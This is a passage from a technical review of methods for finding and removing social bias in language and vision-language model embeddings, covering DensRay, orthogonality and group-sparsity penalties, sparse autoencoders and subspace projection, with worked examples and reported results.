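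qᵀAq = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

The squares c₁², c₂² and so on add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight is on the largest eigenvalue, so the best q is the corresponding eigenvector. The other eigenvectors complete the rotation. This method has no learning rate to choose, and its result is always orthogonal.

A small example shows how this differs from principal component analysis. If the embeddings are father (1, 2), brother (1, −2), mother (−1, 2) and sister (−1, −2), the first coordinate encodes gender and the second separates parents from siblings. The variance is 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so the leading principal component is the second axis, which is unrelated to gender.

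DensRay uses the gender labels. The four pairs of different gender have these differences:

- father − mother = (2, 0)
- father − sister = (2, 4)
- brother − mother = (2, −4)
- brother − sister = (2, 0)

Their matrices ddᵀ add up to diag(16, 32), because the off-diagonal products 8 and −8 cancel. The two same-gender pairs, father − brother and mother − sister, both have the difference (0, 4), and their matrices add up to diag(0, 32). Counting each pair once, with both weights at 0.5:

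A = 0.5 × diag(16, 32) − 0.5 × diag(0, 32) = diag(8, 0)

The largest eigenvalue, 8, is on the first axis, so DensRay selects gender. Without the same-gender pairs, A would be diag(8, 16), and DensRay would wrongly select the second axis, as principal component analysis does.

This cancellation is not peculiar to the example. Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings*, showed that for two classes of equal size, with m vectors each and the means c₁ and c₂, the matrix reduces to:

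A = (m²/2)(c₁ − c₂)(c₁ − c₂)ᵀ

In the example, m is 2 and the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which gives diag(8, 0) again. DensRay's direction is then the difference between the two class means, the method that worked best for Xiao and Li in Spanish and French. A also has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the order of the remaining coordinates is arbitrary.

A distinction with more categories can take up more coordinates. The same study applied DensRay to multilingual BERT, with 10,000 word vectors from each of 104 languages. In the last layer, information identifying the language filled about 100 dimensions, while information about language families filled about 30. Ideology may therefore not fit on one coordinate if there are more than two camps.

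Across eight tests in five languages, Dufter and Schütze found almost the same average correlation for Densifier (0.580) and DensRay (0.581). They also trained both methods on 40 random samples of a word list at each of several sizes. At 512 and 2,048 words, Densifier did much worse on at least one sample, but this problem disappeared when they left out the step that makes the matrix orthogonal again. The reason to prefer DensRay is therefore its reliability, since a linear support vector machine had a higher average correlation than either method (0.618).

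### A penalty instead of a constraint

DensRay can only solve its own objective, and it needs labels. Hofmann and colleagues had no political labels and wanted a rotation that would help a graph model predict links between forums. That problem has no eigenvector solution, so they trained the 768 × 768 matrix R together with the rest of the model and added a penalty for departing from orthogonality:

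penalty = ‖RRᵀ − I‖²_F

The squared Frobenius norm, ‖·‖²_F, is the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix. The penalty is zero if R is orthogonal and positive otherwise. For R = diag(1.1, 1):

RRᵀ − I = diag(1.21, 1) − diag(1, 1) = diag(0.21, 0)

penalty = 0.21² + 0² = 0.0441

This matrix stretches the first coordinate by 10%. A stretch of 20% would cost 0.1936, more than four times as much.

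The penalty is soft because the other losses in the training objective can outweigh it. At a stretch factor of 1.1, its slope is 4 × 1.1 × 0.21 = 0.924. Hofmann and colleagues tried weights of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, so even the largest gives a pull of about 0.009 back towards 1. If the other losses fall faster than that as the coordinate stretches, training will continue to stretch it. The result is therefore only approximately a rotation, and researchers should check how far the final matrix is from orthogonal before they treat the leftover coordinates as an orthogonal complement.

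The orthogonality penalty is easy to add to other losses. Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, applied it to image-recognition networks and noted that its gradient has a simple formula, whereas hard constraints required repeated singular value decompositions. They used orthogonality only to aid training. The penalty helped early on but could slightly reduce accuracy near the end, so they lowered its weight in steps and set it to zero after 120 passes through the data. That schedule would be risky for a bias subspace, because the final matrix has to be close to a rotation.

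Zhao and Schütze (2019), in *A Multilingual BPE Embedding Space for Universal Sentiment Lexicon Induction*, dropped orthogonality altogether. The decomposition in Densifier takes time proportional to the cube of the number of dimensions, so they replaced it with an ordinary penalty on large weights and got sentiment lexicons of comparable quality. This works if the only goal is a sentiment score, but it does not guarantee that distances are preserved or that the remaining coordinates form a complement to the sentiment subspace.

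The evidence that hard constraints work better than soft ones is mixed. *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared them by training a 68-layer network to classify small photographs. Keeping all stretch factors within a narrow band beat the Frobenius penalty, but so did another soft penalty, which targets the direction furthest from orthogonality. The weakness may therefore lie in the Frobenius penalty rather than in soft constraints generally. Image classification results also reveal little about the quality of a rotation.

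Hard constraints have since become easier to combine with other losses. Software can now write an orthogonal matrix as a function of unconstrained numbers. In two dimensions, one angle is enough:

R = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ]

Every value of θ gives an exact rotation, so gradient descent can adjust θ freely. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained an orthogonal matrix under a hard constraint to divide the internal vectors of GPT-2 and two-billion-parameter models into subspaces. They used no labels and trained the matrix to bring each vector close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace.

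They tested the result in GPT-2 by replacing the values in one subspace at a time with those from another sentence. If a subspace holds one kind of information, such as the identity of the previous word, most of the effect should come from that subspace. Their method's average score for this concentration was 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the better version of principal component analysis and 0.21 for a random rotation. The tests did not cover social bias, but they show that an exact rotation can be trained with a complicated objective, so Hofmann and colleagues' method could probably use an exact rotation too.

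*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (August 2026) also supports building the geometry into the model rather than encouraging it with a loss term. A loss term meant to keep the intermediate states of a 12-layer transformer away from its output directions made training collapse in six of eight runs, because the easiest way to satisfy it was to discard dimensions. Inserting a fixed rotation instead worked in seven of eight. The penalty on RRᵀ − I at least discourages this shortcut, since shrinking a direction to zero adds 1 to the penalty.

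DensRay is the most stable method for a distinction with two labelled groups. When the rotation must serve another objective, a built-in constraint gives an exact result. A soft penalty is simpler to add but needs tuning and a final check. For each year of data, Hofmann and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for the model with the rotation and a sparsity penalty, and three for the one without.

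### DensRay in BERT

Apart from the one on language identity, the tests of Densifier and DensRay described so far used static vectors. In December 2020, Liang, Dufter and Schütze used DensRay to remove gender from BERT in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*. They took 23 masculine and 23 feminine words from the "family" category of a standard analogy test and collected Wikipedia text with 5,000 occurrences of these words for BERT-base and 10,000 for BERT-large, split equally between masculine and feminine. They set both weights to 0.5. The paper's prose wrongly describes the objective as pushing words of the same gender apart, but its formula is the correct one given above.

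They computed a gender direction for each layer of the original BERT model in advance. Then, as BERT processed a sentence, they subtracted the gender component from every word's vector at each layer and passed the result to the next. Computing the directions in advance is a compromise, because changing one layer also changes the gender direction in the next.

One of the two rival methods removed the leading principal component of the gendered words' vectors, also in every layer. The other applied conceptors, which shrink many directions by different amounts, only to the last layer, because applying them to all layers ruined BERT's predictions.

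The main test used 320 occupations in sentences such as "he is a professor", with the pronoun hidden. The gap is the average absolute difference between the log probabilities that BERT assigned to "he" and "she". The table also gives the gap's standard deviation across occupations, the perplexity on Wikipedia text and the average score on six GLUE tasks.

| Model | Method | P(he) | P(she) | Gap | Std. dev. | Perplexity | GLUE |
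|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 0.66 | 0.19 | 1.98 | 1.39 | 3.77 | 70.78 |
| BERT-base | Principal component | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 3.95 | 70.37 |
| BERT-base | Conceptor | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 4.46 | 70.18 |
| BERT-base | DensRay | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 3.81 | 70.75 |
| BERT-large | None | 0.63 | 0.19 | 1.82 | 1.30 | 3.29 | 75.82 |
| BERT-large | Principal component | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 3.85 | 73.15 |
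| BERT-large | Conceptor | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 4.13 | 72.20 |
| BERT-large | DensRay | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 3.35 | 74.94 |

In BERT-base, DensRay cut the gap from 1.98 to 0.36, so one pronoun was typically about 1.4 times as likely as the other, down from about seven times. For "professor", the probability of "he" fell from 0.84 to 0.53 and the probability of "she" rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The two probabilities still added up to 0.86 on average, so BERT still predicted a pronoun in that position. With conceptors, the sum fell to 0.28.

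This is a large effect, but the test uses "he" and "she", which are in the family list and so helped define the deleted direction. A fairer test would have left them out. Liang and colleagues also did not train a new probe on the altered vectors. They assumed that the hidden gender clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found would be weaker in contextual embeddings, and acknowledged that this might be a limitation.

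The association tests gave less consistent results. The table shows effect sizes, with an asterisk where the association was significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Model | Topic | None | Principal component | Conceptor | DensRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | BERT-base | Career/family | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| WEAT | BERT-base | Maths/arts | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| WEAT | BERT-base | Science/arts | 0.78 | −0.29 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
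| SEAT | BERT-base | Career/family | 1.04* | −0.08 | 0.77* | 0.36* |
| SEAT | BERT-base | Maths/arts | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.47 |
| SEAT | BERT-base | Science/arts | 0.81* | −0.10 | 0.50* | 0.41* |
| WEAT | BERT-large | Career/family | 1.57* | 0.80 | 1.33* | 0.76 |
| WEAT | BERT-large | Maths/arts | −0.40 | −0.51 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| WEAT | BERT-large | Science/arts | −0.60 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
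| SEAT | BERT-large | Career/family | 0.50* | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| SEAT | BERT-large | Maths/arts | 0.38* | 0.38* | −0.60 | −0.73 |
| SEAT | BERT-large | Science/arts | −0.30 | −0.03 | 0.30 | −0.66 |

DensRay reduced the number of significant associations from five to two, while the principal component method left one and conceptors left three. The principal component method gave the score closest to zero in six of the twelve tests, although in one of them it left the original score unchanged. DensRay gave the closest score in three tests, and in three others it moved the score further from zero. The tests themselves look unreliable here, because with SEAT, BERT-base had a significant association for science but not for maths, the opposite of what May and colleagues had found for BERT.

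DensRay's clearest advantage is that it damaged the model less. Perplexity rose by only 0.04 in BERT-base and 0.06 in BERT-large, compared with 0.18 and 0.56 for the principal component method. The GLUE average was almost unchanged in BERT-base and fell by 0.88 points in BERT-large, where the other methods lowered it by 2.67 and 3.62. In BERT-base, gains on two of the six tasks offset small losses on the other four, such as a drop from 49.15 to 48.04 in judging whether sentences are grammatical. One of those gains, 1.41 points on a pronoun task called WNLI, amounts to a single extra correct answer because the task has only 71 validation examples.

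### Where BERT processes gender

Liang and colleagues then applied DensRay to one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information between words, and BERT-base has 144 of them. The pronoun gap was between 1.0 and 1.4 whichever head they altered, so they concluded that no head is solely responsible for gender. They describe the effect of a single head as not apparent, which is hard to reconcile with the original gap of 1.98. Either this experiment had a different baseline or altering any head reduced the gap considerably.

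Altering one layer at a time made more difference, and the effect was strongest in layers 7 to 10. Liang and colleagues inferred that BERT processes gender mostly in its upper layers. But the early layers may contain just as much gender information, and later layers may be able to rebuild what an early deletion removes.

Deleting more than one direction did not reduce the bias further and harmed the model. The 2021 result on two balanced classes may explain why. In this set-up, only the first direction reflects the difference between the groups, and any others would be arbitrary. Replacing the gender coordinate with its average or a small random number, or standardising it, also worked poorly.

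The direction can also be used to score a sentence by averaging its words' positions along it, with positive values meaning female. "The child played with the doll" scored 0.49, and the same sentence with "car" instead of "doll" scored 0.03. Unlike Kurita and colleagues' template score, this method works for any sentence, but there are too few examples to establish how accurate it is.

### From English to Chinese

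The last experiment tested whether a direction learned from English also works in another language. Liang and colleagues computed the gender directions in multilingual BERT from the English family words and removed them while the model processed Chinese. They translated the occupation sentences and removed duplicates, which left 302.

| Sentences | Method | P(he) | P(she) | Gap | Std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
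| English | None | 0.51 | 0.14 | 1.66 | 0.90 |
| English | DensRay | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.81 |
| Chinese | None | 0.24 | 0.07 | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | DensRay | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.69 |

The Chinese gap fell by 12%, so the direction carries over to some extent. But the method worked poorly in this model even in English, where the gap fell by 20%, compared with 82% in the English-only BERT-base. The combined probability of the two Chinese pronouns also fell from 0.31 to 0.17, which suggests that the deletion damaged the model's ability to predict either pronoun. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that English and Chinese share a gender direction that researchers can remove cleanly.

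## Selecting dimensions with sparsity penalties

A rotation can align a signal with the axes, but it doesn't determine how many coordinates to keep. With Densifier, the researcher chooses that number. Hofmann and colleagues instead determine it during training, using a penalty that shrinks the model's weights and removes any coordinate that contributes too little to the predictions.

### Single weights and whole rows

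In their method, the graph model multiplies the rotated embedding by a weight matrix W with 768 rows, one per coordinate. Row j holds all the weights applied to coordinate j. If the whole row is zero, that coordinate has no effect on the output.

The usual way to get zeros is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. It treats every weight separately, so the zeros can fall anywhere in the matrix. The group penalty adds up the lengths of the rows instead:

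group penalty = ‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + … + ‖w₇₆₈‖

Suppose there are two coordinates and two outputs. Matrix A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and matrix B has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both contain two zeros and have an L1 penalty of 2. The group penalty is 2 for A but √2, or about 1.41, for B, so it favours B, which does not use the second coordinate.

The group penalty produces exact zeros because its pull does not weaken as a row gets shorter. The slope of ‖w‖ is 1 at any length above zero, while weight decay, a common penalty on the squared length, has a slope of 2‖w‖, which approaches zero as the row shrinks. With a penalty weight of λ, a row therefore stays at zero unless lengthening it would reduce the other losses by more than λ per unit of length. Hofmann and colleagues tried λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

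### The proximal step

The length of a row has a sharp point at zero, so ordinary gradient descent tends to step over zero instead of settling there. If a weight is 0.05 and each step moves it by 0.1, it jumps to −0.05 and then back. Deleu and Bengio (2021) note in *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning* that training ends with many small weights and few exact zeros, so the small ones have to be pruned afterwards.

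Proximal gradient descent avoids this by splitting each update in two. It first takes an ordinary gradient step on the smooth losses, here link prediction and orthogonality. It then replaces each row x with the row z that minimises:

½‖z − x‖² + t‖z‖

The threshold t is the learning rate times λ. The first term keeps z close to x and the second makes it shorter. Among all rows of a given length r, the closest to x points in the same direction as x, so only the length remains to be found. The expression becomes ½(r − ‖x‖)² + tr, which is smallest at r = ‖x‖ − t, or at zero if that is negative. This gives:

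z = max(0, 1 − t/‖x‖) × x

With a threshold of 1, the row (3, 4) has length 5, so the factor is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and the new row is (2.4, 3.2). The row (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so its factor would be 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, which is negative, and the whole row becomes zero.

*Adaptive Three Operator Splitting* (2018) gives an L1 version of this step next to the group version. The L1 version moves each weight towards zero by t separately, so (0.5, 4) becomes (0, 3) and the coordinate stays in use. The group version gives about (0.38, 3.01). *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) shows that thresholding individual weights first and then rows combines the two versions.

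Thresholds in practice are far smaller than 1. The highest settings that Hofmann and colleagues tried (a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 0.1) would give a threshold of 0.0001 in plain gradient descent, so a row reaches zero only over many steps. They also trained with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, so the simple formula no longer holds. Deleu and Bengio derived a replacement that directly tests whether a row becomes zero. If it doesn't, its new weights all depend on one unknown number, which a standard root-finding method approximates quickly. They proved that the usual convergence guarantees still hold with this approximation.

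The penalty also shortens the rows it doesn't set to zero, as it did with (3, 4). This matters little for Hofmann and colleagues, who use only the pattern of zeros in W and take the coordinates from the rotation.

A more awkward problem is that the sparsity penalty can fall without any coordinate dropping out. If the matrix R doubles a coordinate and W halves its row, the predictions stay the same but the penalty on that row halves. The orthogonality penalty discourages this. But their loss function doesn't prevent the same kind of rescaling between the two layers of the graph model, where halving all the first-layer weights and doubling all the second-layer weights also leaves the predictions unchanged. The same value of λ can therefore penalise a coordinate by different amounts, so it makes more sense to choose between settings by the size and performance of the resulting subspace.

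### Finding the knee

As the penalty gets stronger, fewer coordinates remain. A plot of performance against the number of coordinates kept typically rises steeply, then flattens after a bend called the knee. *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024) describes the knee as the point beyond which the expected gain no longer justifies the resources required.

Hofmann and colleagues located the knee with an algorithm that Satopää and colleagues published in 2011. In its simplest form, the algorithm rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and picks the point where the curve is highest above the diagonal. The numbers below are invented.

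| Dimensions kept | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Dimensions, rescaled | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Performance, rescaled | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |

The knee is at 20 dimensions, but its position depends on where the curve ends. If the flat part continued to 768 dimensions, the differences at 20 and 40 would become 0.92 and 0.95, and the knee would move to 40. Hofmann and colleagues ended their plot at 100 dimensions because performance did not change after that. They found knees between 6 and 19 dimensions, depending on the year of the Reddit data.

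A knee shows how many coordinates are enough for the prediction, which can be fewer than the number that contain the relevant information. If two coordinates contain the same information, the model can drop one without losing accuracy, and the penalty does not favour keeping both. In the Dutch BERT model of Klein and colleagues, a probe did just as well without the best gender coordinate. A sparse selection could include a few such coordinates and leave out others that contain the same information, so researchers still need to train a new probe on the remaining coordinates.

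### Why the choice of axes matters

The group penalty can select only from the existing coordinates. Suppose that ideology lies along a direction that weights all 768 coordinates equally. To read it, W needs 768 non-zero rows, each of length 1/√768, and the penalty is √768, or about 27.7. If a rotation first puts this direction on one axis, W needs only one non-zero row, of length 1, and the penalty is 1. Weight decay would be 1 in both cases. Because the group penalty is lower with the right rotation, there is good reason to train R and W together, as Hofmann and colleagues did.

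Selecting coordinates without a rotation tends to work poorly in text models. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) switched off individual neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and the models remained about as likely to produce stereotypes. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated features. If this is right, a rotation cannot fully separate the features either, because a 768-dimensional space has only 768 perpendicular axes.

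### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the axes with a larger set of learned directions. It is a small network that converts a model's internal vector x into a much longer vector f, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ and keeps f sparse, either with an L1 penalty on f or by allowing only a fixed number of non-zero entries. Each entry of f is a feature with its own direction in the original space, and x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant.

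The group penalty acts on weights and selects the same few dimensions for every input, whereas the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) penalty acts on activations, so each input can use a different handful of its thousands of features. Training the SAE needs no labels, but researchers usually need them afterwards to find which features respond to gender or race. Since the SAE has more features than the embedding has dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Switching off a "gender" feature can therefore leave gender information in other features whose directions overlap with it.

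### Select-and-Project and DebiasLens

Two recent debiasing methods use SAEs in different ways. Both were developed for vision-language models, which process images as well as text, so their results are not direct evidence about BERT or other text-only models.

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) used an SAE only to find a direction, which they then projected out of the original vectors. They worked with CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable vectors, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on about 37 million images. Their method, Select-and-Project, has three steps:

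- It ranks the features by how differently they respond to images of men and of women, using a technique called Stylist, and keeps the top k.
- It trains a classifier to predict gender from those features, and uses the classifier's weights to add up the features' encoder directions into one axis.
- It projects that axis out of every image vector.

An optional step, interpolation, blends encoder weights before the projection to preserve accuracy. The table shows results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. KL divergence and MaxSkew measure how much the gender mix of retrieved images differs from that of the whole collection, so lower is better. The last column gives the AUC for classifying hair colour in the group where it is lowest, such as blonde women.

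| Selection | What is removed | KL divergence | MaxSkew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Linear probe | Encoder axis | 0.056 | 0.250 | 0.632 |
| Stylist | Encoder axis | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Stylist | Decoder axis | 0.067 | 0.299 | 0.652 |
| Stylist | Features set to zero | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
| Stylist | Encoder axis, interpolated | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |

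With the features Stylist selected, projecting out the encoder axis did better than setting the features to zero on all three measures, while projecting out the decoder axis did better only on worst-group AUC. Interpolation restored almost all of the lost accuracy but gave up more than half of the reduction in KL divergence. Bărbălau and colleagues report a 3.2-fold improvement over conventional SAE debiasing. That baseline, with a KL divergence of 0.260, is easy to beat because it more than doubled the unmodified model's bias. The interpolated version reduced KL divergence by 30% compared with unmodified CLIP. It was more useful when combined with BendVLM, a method that adjusts the text query, and lowered that method's KL divergence from 0.019 to 0.010.

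Each new model needs its own SAE, and the interpolation works only for attributes with two values. Bărbălau and colleagues also did not test whether reducing one bias made another worse.

DebiasLens, which An, Jang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, switches features off directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on face images or captions, with eight times as many features as the model has dimensions. A feature counts as specific to a group, such as women, if it is active in at least 90% of that group's examples but in less than 90% of every other group's. DebiasLens sets each group's most active specific feature to zero, rebuilds the vector, and mixes 60% of the rebuilt vector with 40% of the original.

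When An and colleagues applied this method to CLIP's text encoder, the gender skew of retrieved images (multiplied by 100) fell from 21.9 to 7.1 for adjectives, from 33.5 to 16.2 for occupations, from 19.8 to 14.2 for activities and from 32.5 to 8.1 for stereotypes. The method had the lowest skew of all the methods for adjectives and stereotypes, but BendVLM had lower skew for occupations and activities. In InternVL2, a model that answers questions about images, the method cut the share of prompts with significantly different answers for men and women by 40–50%.

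A control experiment on CLIP's image encoder makes it doubtful that the gender features were responsible. The table shows the skew when the rebuilt vector fully replaced the original.

| Features switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Racial skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

The age and race features clearly affected age and race bias respectively. The gender features reduced gender skew no more than random features did, and less than the age features did. In a related test, gender skew was 18.8 without any edit, so most of the improvement probably comes from passing the image vectors through the SAE, which also damages them. When the SAE's output fully replaced the original vectors, accuracy on a simple image classification task fell from 99.5% to 59.1%, and a retrieval system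 that makes more random errors will tend to look more balanced. At the recommended 60% mix, accuracy was still 97.5%. An and colleagues report that features in the text encoder were more specific to gender.

### Tests on text models

Hegde (2024), in *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs*, argued that SAEs can detect gender bias in language models and reduce it without extensive retraining or special datasets. A better-known method from the same year is SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It starts from a classifier built on a language model and finds the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy. A person then reviews these features and switches off those irrelevant to the task. In the test, the classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies after training on data in which gender revealed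 the profession. According to the Bau Lab, SHIFT almost completely removed the classifier's reliance on gender.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this dataset is too simple to validate the method. The features SHIFT removes track individual tokens. In biographies, words such as "she" reveal gender, so SHIFT's success on this dataset is weak evidence that it can remove bias spread across a whole text.

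Hospital records are a harder test. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using SAEs with about 16,000 features. They trained a probe with an L1 penalty to predict from the features whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

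Artificially raising this feature increased the share of "yes" answers to whether a patient might become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the corresponding features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. These results are strong evidence that the feature can influence the output. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

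Switching off the feature worked well in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%. The results for two other conditions were similar.

In more realistic tasks, the models had to judge a patient's risk or need for pain medication from a case description that stated the patient's race. Ahsan and Wallace switched off seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This had no effect on the racial gap in three of five tests. In the other two, it reduced the gap from 0.51 to about 0.46 and from 0.18 to about 0.15, measured as a difference in the log odds of "yes". Telling the models to ignore race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.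 Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread out and mixed with clinical concepts in complex ones.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that steering a model's internal vectors along a race direction affected its mortgage decisions, but SAEs at four layers contained no features that tracked race once credit score, income and other factors were held constant. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), features chosen for their influence on the output and features chosen for their correlation with demographic labels had different effects on different kinds of bias.

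A learned dictionary does not always give each concept its own feature either. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels by women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, then trained one SAE for each of its eight layers. Of the 523 features that responded selectively to at least one of eleven themes, 74 had men as their main theme. Features in later layers distinguished less sharply between themes. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested whether four SAEs for GPT-2 could separate the country a city is in from its continent, and found them no better at this than the model's neurons.

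### Coordinates or subspaces

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to look for bias in individual coordinates of CLIP embeddings. Jung and colleagues' SFID method (2024) finds the 100 coordinates that best predict an attribute such as gender and replaces them with neutral averages. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* that this cannot work, because bias is distributed over several directions that do not line up with the coordinates.

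They first compared which 100 of CLIP's 512 coordinates best predicted each attribute. Gender and race shared 37 coordinates, age and gender 31, and age and race 20. Two random sets of 100 would share about 19.5, so the overlap between age and race is no more than chance, although they describe the results as severe entanglement. The 100 best coordinates for gender in two image collections had only 40 in common, which is about twice the chance level but too few to transfer the edit reliably.

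Zhao and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from new linear probes on the edited vectors. They compared SFID with their own method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the directions it uses. The table shows how accurately the probes predicted each attribute.

| Edit | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| SFID, 100 gender coordinates | 71.3% | 94.0% | 59.9% |
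| 1 gender direction | 71.4% | 92.9% | 60.2% |
| 5 gender directions | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| 10 gender directions | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 5 race directions | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| 10 race directions | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 age directions | 69.6% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 age directions | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Guessing | 14.3% | 50% | 11.1% |

SFID replaced a fifth of the coordinates but removed almost no gender information, whereas projecting out five well-chosen directions removed most of it. The comparison somewhat favours projection, because it targets the information that linear classifiers use and the test is a linear classifier. Still, a gender probe reached 94% accuracy after SFID, so SFID almost certainly misses most of the signal.

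The table also shows that a subspace can be too large. Removing ten age directions made gender harder to predict than removing ten gender directions did. It made age only slightly harder to predict than removing five age directions did, so the extra directions mostly carried information other than age.

Projection had a much smaller advantage over SFID in applications than in the embeddings, a pattern similar to that seen with WEAT. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between demographic groups in how often three models assigned people to each occupation. SFID reduced the gap from 11.1–11.7 to 9.6–10.2, and projection to 9.6–9.9. The two methods differed by at most 0.21, with standard deviations of about 0.8. Projection also had lower skew in image retrieval for all three models, but those differences were small compared with the standard deviations.

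There seems to be no direct reply to the paper. Its argument does not rule out SAEs, because it applies to a model's original coordinates, whereas SAE features are learned directions, and any group of them spans a subspace. The disagreement is then partly about the choice of axes, since a rotation can align any subspace with a set of coordinate axes. It is still unclear how many directions a bias occupies and whether they also carry other information.

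Some signals are also unsuited to a sparse code. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE used two features to represent one line. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by these features and trained a new SAE, almost no such features appeared, which suggests that they reflect the model rather than a quirk of SAE training. The study did not examine social bias, but if a bias behaves this way, switching off one feature of a pair would remove only one side of the axis, while projecting out the axis would remove both.

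Work from 2026 has mostly treated bias as a subspace with several dimensions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of other models' answers and finds that its biases occupy roughly three to five dimensions. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes four directions from the output of selected attention heads and reports that this preserves useful functions that switching off the whole head would destroy. *GGSS* (2026) finds a subspace from images that differ only in a protected attribute and rotates a vision-language model's internal vectors away from it.

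With these methods, the researcher still has to choose the number of directions. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* uses four throughout, and Zhao and colleagues used five in all their applications. The group penalty and the knee base that number on performance on a task, but this requires a task that depends on the bias and little else.

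## Using a social network in place of word lists

Hofmann and colleagues chose to predict which political forums on Reddit share many users. People tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, so forums that share users probably have similar politics. If they do, the part of a word's embedding that helps predict which forums share users should be the ideological part. Grammar should help little, because these forums have no obvious reason to put "immigrants" in the same grammatical role.

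Ideally, the subspace would hold all the information about the links, and its orthogonal complement would hold none. The training rewards capturing this information in the subspace, but no term in the loss penalises keeping it in the complement as well.

The best-known earlier work to map Reddit through shared users is *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2021), by Waller and Anderson. According to *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023), Waller and Anderson ran word2vec with forums as the "words" and commenters as the "contexts", which gave each forum a vector of 150 numbers. To find a partisan axis, they had to name a pair of forums that differ in politics but are otherwise similar. Hofmann and colleagues need no such pair. They also leave the number of political camps open, since a network can have several clusters, rather than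 assuming a single left–right axis.

### From a BERT vector to a predicted link

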